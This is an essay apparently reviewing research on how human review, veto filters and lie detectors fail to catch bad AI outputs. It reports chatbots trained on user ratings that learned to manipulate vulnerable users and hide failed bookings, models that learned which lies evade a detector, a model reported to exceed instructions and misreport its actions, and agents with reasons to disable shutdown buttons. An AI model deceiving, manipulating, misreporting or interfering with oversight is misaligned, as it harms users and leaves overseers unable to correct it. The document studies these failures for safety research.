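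For some conversations, the researchers used best-of-n sampling. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies and the person saw only the one with the largest predicted effect.

With two openly available Llama models, selection added 2.32 points, or about a third, to an average shift of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. With the leading commercial models of the time, selection added only 0.63 points to a shift of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more alike, which left the reward model less to choose from.

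These effects are modest for such strong selection. Choosing among 12 candidates each turn can make a single reply at most 12 times as likely, but over seven turns it can make a particular series of replies up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely. The shift still grew by only a couple of points, which suggests that the pool contained few replies with an extraordinary effect on people, or that the reward model failed to identify them. This is only a lower bound on the effect of selection, because all 12 candidates followed the same randomly assigned strategy, such as telling stories or citing facts. A wider pool would probably have included more persuasive replies.

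Although the reward model wasn't designed to favour false claims, the replies it selected contained more factual claims in total, about one extra per conversation, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. To test whether falsehood itself was persuasive, the researchers told one Llama model to make things up. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but persuasion didn't increase. The inaccuracy was therefore probably a by-product of saying more. An overseer who approves such a reply still approves its false claims along with the rest.

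Two studies from 2026 repeat parts of this work with newer models, though neither repeats the selection of replies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people and confirms that the models persuade. On one immigration policy, a conversation with a model raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But telling the models to use facts and evidence, the most effective strategy in the *Science* experiments, had no overall advantage here, and with GPT-4.1 it did clearly worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

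*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with elite competitive debaters, among others. The models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, apparently because they could say more, and faster. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

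People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. The persuasion also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Fading doesn't help if an approval is final, but an overseer who can still undo a decision months later may see it more clearly if they review it then.

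### An adviser who is always wrong

A change of political opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, so these experiments can't be used to count false passes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with right answers, mostly in physics and probability. Each person answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

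When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they soon adjusted. The assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%. The questions were hard. A separate group that answered them alone got only 47% right with two options to choose from, so people had little knowledge of their own to check a confident assistant against.

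Like the group without feedback, overseers in a veto filter often don't find out whether their approvals were right. They learn about a false pass only if the fault later comes to light, and a fault that suppresses objections may never do so. They can therefore approve bad work for a long time without seeing a reason to trust it less. Even with feedback, people started from high trust and lowered it only after seeing mistakes, so overseers would usually offer little resistance to faulty work early on.

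### Rare errors

People also overlook faults that nobody has tried to hide, especially when those faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who rarely found anything stopped searching sooner.

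Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They found that many people had noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit, and the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then showed in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* that the effect persisted in a harder luggage search. With permission prompts, some users probably approve a command by reflex and see the problem a second later, while others never see it. An undo button helps only the first group.

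The effect also occurs among experts at their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read just those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

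This matters for AI review because developers often put an automatic check before the human one. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. An automatic filter catches 950 of these and passes the rest, including 50 bad outputs of a kind it can't detect. If a human reviewer's miss rates match those in the luggage experiment, the results are as follows.

| | Person alone | Filter, then person |
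|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs the person sees | 1,000 in 10,000 | 50 in 9,050 |
| Person's miss rate | 16% | 30% |
| All bad outputs approved | 160 | 15 |
| Approved outputs with faults the filter can't detect | 8 | 15 |

The filter is still well worth having, since it removes more than nine-tenths of the false passes. But the reviewer now misses nearly twice as many of the faults that only a person could catch, because the filter has removed the obvious failures that kept the reviewer alert. A developer who measures the filter and the reviewer separately and multiplies their miss rates will overestimate how well they work together.

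Applying findings about pictures to plans and code is an inference, and none of the studies above tested it on AI review. Anthropic's planted commands come closest to a test. Each tester met only one in a whole session, and most missed it. We would expect that if rarity makes people careless, but Anthropic had no comparison group that met dangerous commands often. Claude Code users also reject plans far more often than permission prompts. This fits the same explanation, because users who often find something to change in a plan have a reason to read the next one. But plans also involve more matters of taste, and they may be worse than the actions users are asked to permit.

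*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), a later series of experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, found that when targets were rare, people could tell them from clutter as well as when targets were common, but demanded stronger evidence before reporting one. They missed more targets but also raised fewer false alarms. Fewer false alarms help in the model of repeated reviews, because vetoing fewer good candidates slows the drift towards ones that suppress objections. Being slow to object is sensible when faults are rare and missing one does no more harm than a false alarm, but it is a bad policy when the rare fault is a command that deletes a database.

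### Approval fatigue

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The user of a coding agent has to do their own work while judging a stream of requests to run commands or change files. After enough requests they stop reading closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call *approval fatigue*. They also gradually lose *situation awareness*, their grasp of what the agent has done and what state the project is in. Without it, they can't easily judge the next request even if they read every word.

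The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the routine work, its operator gets less practice and follows events less closely, but still has to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but the high rate of false passes in coding benchmarks shows that the second is risky.

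They don't measure how often tired users approve bad requests. The best evidence is that Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the planted commands later in a session. The agent can't have caused this decline by working better, because Anthropic chose the commands. But tiredness may not be the only cause. After fifty harmless prompts, a tester has learned to expect another harmless one, which is the rare-target effect again. People who click quickly may also reach fifty prompts more often than careful people. The cause matters because a rest would help someone who is tired but wouldn't change what they have learned to expect.

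Even at the start of a session, testers missed more than four-fifths of the dangerous commands. Fatigue made them miss more, but regular breaks alone could not have made their review a good check.

The behavior of experienced users supports a less gloomy account, in which they stop checking every step in advance and watch for trouble instead. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users let Claude Code approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, whereas we would expect them to interrupt it less if they had simply stopped paying attention. Watching for trouble may be a better use of their attention, but interruptions show only the problems that users noticed, and we don't know how many they missed.

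Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often partway through a plan that the user must keep in mind. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Some of their other evidence is less relevant. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, for example, but that is weak evidence about how well people review code.

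### The proposed feedback loop

The more serious worry is that training could make oversight worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues propose a loop in which tired overseers approve quickly and developers treat their approvals as a sign of success. Training then favours whatever gets quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals contains even less information about quality. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards approval even when approval is no longer a reliable sign of good work.

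Mitchell and colleagues rightly call the loop "potential", because the evidence for its steps varies a lot. Anthropic's planted commands give fairly direct evidence for the first step, since reviewers caught less as a session went on. Developers do train models on human feedback and watch how users respond to deployed agents, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that any developer trains an agent on clicks at a permission prompt. A developer who knows that users approve nearly every prompt has good reason not to.

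The reading and programming experiments support the next step, in which training for approval makes bad work easier to approve. But the reviewers in those experiments were paid to be accurate and weren't obviously tired. The training also had serious faults, and it used a fixed reward rather than collecting new approvals from people whose judgement the model had already weakened. Studies in which developers train directly on users' ratings are also relevant to this step.

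The last step, in which easier outputs further weaken reviewers' judgement, is mostly conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that users prefer and trust models that agree with them, and that people rate conversations favourably even when the conversations leave them with less accurate beliefs. These findings make the step plausible, but they don't show that reviewers get worse from one version of a model to the next. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to train an agent on reviewers' approvals, give the new version to the same reviewers, and repeat this several times, measuring how many known faults the reviewers caught in each round. Mitchell and colleagues report no such experiment.

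The loop also doesn't have to keep getting worse. If an agent can usually do the work properly, good work may be the easiest way to win approval, even from a tired reviewer. Chandna and colleagues saw something like this. Once they restored the full stories, training against the same general kind of reward made the model more accurate. The danger is greatest where the agent often fails and the failures are hard to see.

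### Telling better work from weaker review

Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of an agent's good actions, and the approval rate rises from about 90% to 97%. Either of these changes could explain the rise.

| | Before | Better work | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions that are bad | 10% | 1.25% | 10% |
| Bad actions the reviewer catches | 80% | 80% | 12% |
| Approval rate | 90% | 97% | 97% |
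| Bad actions approved per 1,000 proposed | 20 | 2.5 | 88 |

The approval rate is the same in the last two columns, but the number of bad actions that get through differs by a factor of 35. The simplest way to tell the two cases apart is to have somebody slowly recheck a random sample of the approved actions. In a sample of 200, we would expect about 18 bad actions if the review has weakened and probably none or one if the work has improved. This works only if the second reviewer can see faults that the first one missed. An expert with an hour can find many coding errors, but may be misled by the same persuasive summary unless they examine the work itself.

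An easier test is to show reviewers actions in random order. The average quality of the work then can't depend on its position in the queue, so if approval rises steadily through the afternoon, the change must be in the reviewers. This detects fatigue within a day, but not a slow decline over months. To detect that, a developer can occasionally give reviewers old cases with known answers, or plant faults in live work.

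Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching how reviewers behave. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be less attentive, but they may also have become faster through practice. It is more revealing to check whether they spend longer on complicated actions than on simple ones, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise, since a skilled reviewer with a good agent should still do both. These signs are proposals, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking them amounts to workplace surveillance and that reviewers can easily game them, for example by waiting ten seconds before clicking if they know that the software times each decision.

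None of these measures shows what a reviewer thought they were approving. Lang and Forré propose modelling this, so that training treats an approval as a response to what the person believed had happened rather than what did happen. In their robot example, approval of the hand in front of the ball would count as evidence that people want the ball grasped. The work is theoretical, and nobody can write down everything a reviewer believes. But a developer could try a small version by occasionally asking reviewers, before they approve a command, what they expect it to do. If someone approves a command that deletes the customer database because they think it clears out temporary files, their approval is evidence only that they wanted the temporary files gone.

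## Training on what survives the veto

A filter that only discards bad outputs does not change the model that produced them. If developers then train the model on the outputs that passed, faults the reviewers missed can become much more common in the next batch.

Suppose a travel company's booking tool is broken. The company's AI assistant admits this to 90% of customers, tells 5% that their booking succeeded, and talks the other 5% out of travelling. Customers give their highest ratings to the false confirmations and their lowest to the admissions. A reviewer vetoes every false confirmation but sees nothing wrong with advising somebody not to travel. In the last two rows of the table, the company trains the assistant on the 60 best-rated conversations out of 1,000, and we assume it learns to copy them perfectly.

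| | Admits the failure | Claims success | Discourages the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Veto only | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Training on ratings, no veto | 0% | 83% | 17% |
| Training on ratings after the veto | 17% | 0% | 83% |

The veto alone barely changes how often the assistant discourages customers, but the veto and training on the ratings together make discouragement the usual response. The reviewer then has no false confirmations left to veto, so it passes everything, even though the assistant now fails most of its customers instead of one in ten.

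Most of the harm here comes from the ratings. If the company trained on every conversation that passed the veto, discouragement would stay at 5.3%, because nothing would favour it over an honest admission. Training on what passes a veto is most dangerous when something else, such as a rating or a sale, rewards the fault that the veto misses.

### Testing whole models

A developer can also treat a whole model as the candidate. Suppose a lab has many ideas for how to train a model, and 10% of them produce an *aligned* one, meaning a model that tries to do what its developers intend. The lab also has a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the model is aligned or not. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and nine of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and nine of those pass too. So if the lab throws away every model that fails and tries another idea until one passes, the model that passes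 has a 50% chance of being aligned. On average, the lab trains between five and six models to get one that passes.

That is expensive, so the lab may prefer to make passing the test part of the training. Suppose a slight adjustment can get a misaligned model through the test without making it any better aligned. Training will probably produce that adjustment. Every model then passes, and the chance that the lab's model is aligned is still 10%.

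The 50% follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is a prediction about how training behaves, and it assumes that faking a pass is easier than becoming aligned. Redrawing just repeats until a model passes, without searching for a way past the test, though some misaligned models pass by luck. In practice, redrawing also involves a slow kind of search, because developers look at the scores of earlier models when they choose what to try next.

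Redrawing also does little for a lab with poor ideas and a poor test. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. More tests would help. In the original example, a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the chance that a passing model is aligned from 50% to 90%, though the lab would need about eleven models for each one that passed both. But a misaligned model that passes one test may well pass a similar one, just as language models used as judges tend to miss the same errors.

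### What a failure reveals about the next attempt

This calculation assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. But a lab's ideas come from the same people and rest on the same understanding of the problem, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 10%, and if it comes on the third, about 1%. A lab that keeps trying will eventually get a pass, and its chance of an aligned model, averaged over all these cases, is the 10% it started with.

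Redrawing therefore helps only if some of the ideas work and others don't. Real cases probably fall between fully independent ideas and this extreme. If so, each failure should lower the lab's confidence in the next pass. Similarly, programs that passed their tests on the third attempt were much more likely to be wrong than those that passed on the first.

Another reply is that training on a test can be worthwhile even if it ruins the test. In the original example, aligned models pass nine times as often as misaligned ones, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test pushes this ratio towards 1, but it can also raise the share of models that are aligned. If it made every model pass but raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the lab would do better than the even odds it gets by redrawing. This could happen if a model early in training is too weak to fake a pass and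 keeps the dispositions it acquires at that stage. Both conditions are speculative, as is the assumption that faking is always the easier way to pass.

With an 18% pass rate, a lab that can afford three full training runs has only a 45% chance of seeing any model pass. It would do better to test small, cheap trial models, drop the ideas that keep failing, and leave the test out of the final run. The lab would then be using the test to choose a method without training any model to pass it, though small models may not fail in the same ways as large ones.

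Labs sometimes discard a finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. According to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026), the tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to accurately report what it had done. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process" that comes before even internal use.

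This is a costly veto on a whole model, which is some evidence that the company takes its test seriously. How much a later pass would mean depends on how the developers respond to the failure. If they work out why the model misreported its actions and change the training that caused it, the test can still catch other problems. If they train the next model on the test cases until it passes, they are much closer to the 10% case. Successive models from one company also share most of their training methods, so they are far from independent samples.

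### Keeping the audience's favourite

In the simplest kind of training on survivors, the model writes two versions of something, an audience picks one, and the model trains on the winner. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two openly available models of about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. They had the models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories, and instructed them to stay truthful.

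Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each read both versions and chose one. El and Zou kept the majority's favourite, discarded the other version, and trained each model once on the favourites from 1,024 products, candidates or news stories. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the source material to check for harmful content. The table gives the share of messages in which it found harmful content.

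| | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, but disinformation in Llama's social media posts did not, so an audience's choices don't always favour falsehood. The same nine rates rose in a variant that also trained the models to predict the audience's comments, and disinformation in Qwen's posts reached 4.8%.

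The audience saw only the messages, which helps explain the result. One pitch from the variant described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A simulated customer couldn't know that, and the invented detail made the pitch more specific. In a post about a bombing, the variant raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80, and only someone who had read the article could have objected.

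The experiment is weaker evidence than its title suggests, because many of the changes are small. If each of the 1,024 test products got one pitch, the rise in Qwen's misrepresentation is about five pitches, which could easily be chance. Training also gave Qwen almost no advantage in sales (its pitches won 50.08% of contests against the untrained model's), so the extra misrepresentation can't have won many customers. Some of the paper's headline comparisons combine different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from training Llama on the favourites alone and the deception figure from the variant. With the favourites alone, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

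El and Zou checked the simulated audience against real people in one case. People compared pitches from the trained Llama variant with pitches from the untrained model and preferred the trained variant's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. So people shared the simulated customers' preference, at least for sales pitches.

Choosing between two messages is also about the weakest form of selection possible. If training only copies the preferred messages, a single round can at most double how often any message appears. Disinformation in Qwen's posts more than doubled, from about 17 posts before training to 41 after, so the model may have learned a general habit, such as adding dramatic detail, and applied it more widely than the examples did. The evidence for this is weak because the counts are small.

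### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are cheaper than paid reviews. The researchers selected much more strongly, over many rounds, and then tried to repair the damage with vetoes.

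The researchers started with Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, it talked with users simulated by a language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. They repeated this with the retrained chatbot until the ratings stopped rising. They ran the experiment in four settings.

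| Setting | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

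The chatbot gave some bad advice at the start but otherwise behaved almost entirely well. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The method relied on random variation between replies and had no special way of seeking out bad behaviour. But if slightly more indulgent replies get slightly better ratings, each round makes the chatbot more likely to give replies that were very rare in the round before. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed the same behaviour.

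In these first experiments, harmful replies could win over every user. That assumption is reasonable for the booking setting, where users can't see that the tool failed, but not for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. The vulnerable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or heavily reliant on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

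In a follow-up with equal numbers of each group, the profiles didn't mention gullibility. The only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, yet the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, the chatbot could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully towards 75% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others.

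The users are the overseers here, and the chatbot learned which of them wouldn't object. This barely shows in average figures. If 2% of conversations are harmful, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also detected no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable.

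Reading the chatbot's reasoning would have been only a limited help. When Williams and colleagues asked it to write out its reasons before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. These passages may not reflect how the model arrived at its replies, but a reviewer who took them at face value would think the assistant meant well. Some passages contained open plans to manipulate the user for the user's benefit, which an attentive reviewer could have caught.

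### Four kinds of veto model

An outsider can usually see that a therapist shouldn't encourage gambling, even if the patient is delighted. Williams and colleagues added a *veto model*, a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) that read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. They tried four versions. The first had a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour, the second had a longer set of written principles, and the third scored harm from 1 to 5 and vetoed anything above 2. The fourth used the same instruction as the first, but added the vetoed conversations to the examples to avoid instead of discarding them.

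The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. Combining the stricter harm score with training against the vetoed conversations didn't give the full benefit of both.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is arguably better for the customer, who doesn't turn up at the airport without a ticket. But a customer with a false confirmation would soon have discovered the problem and complained, whereas one who decides not to travel may never find out that the booking tool was broken.

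Williams and colleagues gave this veto model the failed tool calls that the customer couldn't see, and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. When they examined the conversations that survived the veto, they found that the model had failed in two ways.

In the booking and advice settings, the veto model didn't detect the subtler steering, so many of the conversations it passed were still bad. These are ordinary false passes, and training made them more common, as in the travel company example.

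In the therapy and politics settings, the veto model removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were borderline at worst. Training on them still produced a consistently harmful chatbot, which had generalized from mild examples to behavior more harmful than any of them. The examples it was trained to avoid may have contributed. An honest reply that annoyed the user would get a low rating and be included among those examples, and a veto on harmful conversations would not remove it. A developer who vetoes training data should therefore check the examples the model learns to avoid as well as those it learns to imitate.

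Williams and colleagues also added ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up as much as three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though they improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. This is a small-scale case of what the argument about testing whole models predicts.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

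Language models playing users rated all of these conversations, not real people. Most ratings came from another copy of Llama 3, but Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini in the advice setting because Llama wasn't realistic enough there. A model playing a gullible patient may be easier to please than a real patient, and the chatbot may have learned tactics that work only in the simulation. Some of the settings were also artificial. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience of it within the conversation, which improved their later ratings.

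Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, not how often it does. They add that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a small minority of users need to resemble the simulated ones. That is a good answer to the objection that most people wouldn't reward such replies, but it is still unclear whether a developer with millions of noisy, real ratings would get the same result, since most people never rate anything and those who do have all sorts of reasons. In the earlier experiment, paid reviewers approved more wrong answers after training, which is some evidence that real people can be won over too. But that experiment involved convincing arguments and confusing code, not encouragement of self-destructive habits.

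The vetoes may also have worked less well than they appear to, because GPT-4o-mini both made them and, with different instructions, did most of the measuring of harm afterwards. If it can't detect some kind of manipulation, that kind would pass the veto and also be missing from the results.

Veto filters that use paid reviewers have some protection against output tailored to an individual. A chatbot can learn who its users are by talking to them, but a model usually has no information about the particular reviewer who will judge its output, so it can learn only what works on reviewers in general. A school that always sends its timetables to the same deputy head loses this protection.

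### When a filter teaches honesty

Training on filtered data can also work as intended. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tried to find out when it does. They built a set of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that the facts contradict. They used 5% of the examples to train a *lie detector*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. They then used the detector to help label the rest.

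If the detector flagged a lie, the pair went to a careful labeller, who chose the truthful answer about 88% of the time. If the detector missed the lie, the pair went to a cheaper labeller, who chose the lie 73% of the time because it was more appealing. The model then trained on the choices of these labellers, which were formulas rather than people.

By these figures, a typical lie usually loses to the truth if the detector catches more than about 38% of lies. A model that couldn't predict which lies would get caught should therefore learn to be honest at any detection rate above that. But models trained on their own outputs could predict it. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, they lied on the vast majority of questions, and nearly all their lies got past it. In one run with a detection rate of 57%, 93% of the answers were lies, compared with 8% at a detection rate of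 95%.

Models that learned from the fixed pairs of answers, without producing any of their own during training, were far more honest, lying in under 25% of answers at realistic detection rates. They could learn how often labellers preferred lies overall, but had little chance to find out which lies worked. Similarly, a filter holds up better when models are redrawn than when they are trained to pass it, because redrawn models can't experiment with the filter.

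Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model also reduced deception. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception down towards zero, while with a weak penalty around 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The starting model had already learned to be fairly honest and the penalty preserved that honesty, so it would presumably be much less useful with a starting model that lied.

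A high detection rate also gives the model fewer undetected lies to learn from. If a developer labels 60,000 pairs, a detector that catches 70% of lies misses 18,000, which is plenty for the model to learn what kind of lie gets through, while one that catches 99% misses only 600. More capable models need fewer examples, so Cundy and Gleave worried that this protection would weaken as models grew.

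Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models up to 32 billion. They let every model learn from its own outputs but held its KL divergence from the starting point to the same small value. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was similar but noisier for Qwen, and for both families it was less reliable at lower detection rates.

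The worry hasn't come true so far, although part of the reasoning behind it was right. At detection rates of 80% and below, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies. But larger models also lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the limit on drift kept their behaviour close to where it started. A developer who allows much more drift can't count on the same result.

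An undetected lie in 14% of answers is still a lot, but the figure is high partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as detected only if the detector's confidence was at least 99.9%. A lower threshold would catch some of the lies it missed. Cundy and Gleave found something similar in a model that had learned to evade its detector. Most of its lies scored just low enough to pass, but many still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them while raising more false alarms. They recommend keeping a separate monitor out of the labelling to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training.

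Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that is closer to a plain veto. It marks down every answer the detector flags, without sending any to a careful labeller. At detection rates of 90% or more, 10–20% of answers were undetected lies, about the same as with the careful labellers. A developer could therefore skip expensive review at this stage, but would still need trustworthy labels to train the detector.

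The detector also needs training data that resembles the material it will check. When the researchers trained it on a different set of questions, it could catch most lies only by also flagging many truthful answers. It wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers for Qwen models at a detection rate of 90%, and about half for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a detection rate of 99%. A detector trained on other models' answers had the same problem with answers that the model wrote itself.

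Surprisingly, these false alarms didn't make the models more deceptive, even in the version that marks down everything flagged. This is probably because the experiment pairs truthful answers with lies. If the detector flags half of the truthful answers and nearly all the lies, the truthful answer either ties with the lie or beats it, and by the labelling formula it wins about 69% of the time. In a real filter, a flagged truthful answer might instead lose to a vague or evasive one that the detector doesn't flag.

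Both papers compare only true answers with false ones, and Cundy and Gleave count an answer as deceptive only if it contradicts the background facts. The booking assistant that asks whether you really want to see New York in this weather contradicts no facts, so its question wouldn't count. A detector trained on plain falsehoods might still pick up something unusual in the model's internal activity, but neither experiment tested that.

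## Tampering with the veto itself

The models in the last experiments learned what users and detectors would let through, but they couldn't change a rating after a user gave it or switch a detector off. An agent that acts in the world may be able to do both. It could disconnect a stop button, edit the log that records a rejection, or make sure the overseer is somewhere else. Whether it gains anything from interfering depends on how objections are counted in its goal or training score, and the obvious ways of counting them give it a reason to interfere.

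### Penalizing the button press

Suppose a warehouse robot earns 10 points for finishing a job, and a supervisor can stop it with a button. The supervisor wants to stop 30% of jobs. The developers want the robot to avoid whatever makes supervisors press the button, so they give it −20 points for a job that ends in a press. The robot can start work straight away, or it can first disconnect the button, which takes time and loses it 1 point.

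| | Supervisor is content (70%) | Supervisor wants to stop the job (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button connected | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Disconnect the button first | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The penalty does encourage better work. If working more carefully loses the robot 3 points but means that the supervisor wants to stop only 5% of jobs, its average rises from 1 to 5.65. But the robot still scores more by disconnecting the button, and a larger penalty widens the gap. Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem either, because a robot that scores nothing for a stopped job averages 7 points with the button connected and 9 with it disconnected.

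Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, work out when interference pays. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Interfering with the button pays if

c < v − pχ/δ

where c is the payoff when somebody presses the button, and v is the payoff for interfering and then finishing undisturbed. The cost of interfering is χ, p is the chance that nobody presses if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ is how much interfering raises that chance. For the robot, the right-hand side is 9 − 0.7 × 1/0.3, or about 6.7. So the robot leaves the button connected only if a stopped job earns at least two-thirds as much as a finished one.

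Rewarding a stop too highly creates the opposite problem. If a stopped job earns 20 points, the robot does best by getting somebody to press the button, such as by driving at people. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows both errors on a small grid, where an agent has to cross a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. If the rules forbid it to refuse requests, its best route includes a detour to a button that disables the requests. If it is rewarded for accepting them, it loops back to trigger more. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), however, drops the usual rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

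The developers could also penalize the agent for disconnecting the button, and such penalties work for every form of interference they think of. Soares and colleagues object that an agent with a reason to avoid correction has a reason to look for a form that the penalties don't cover. They compare the approach to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

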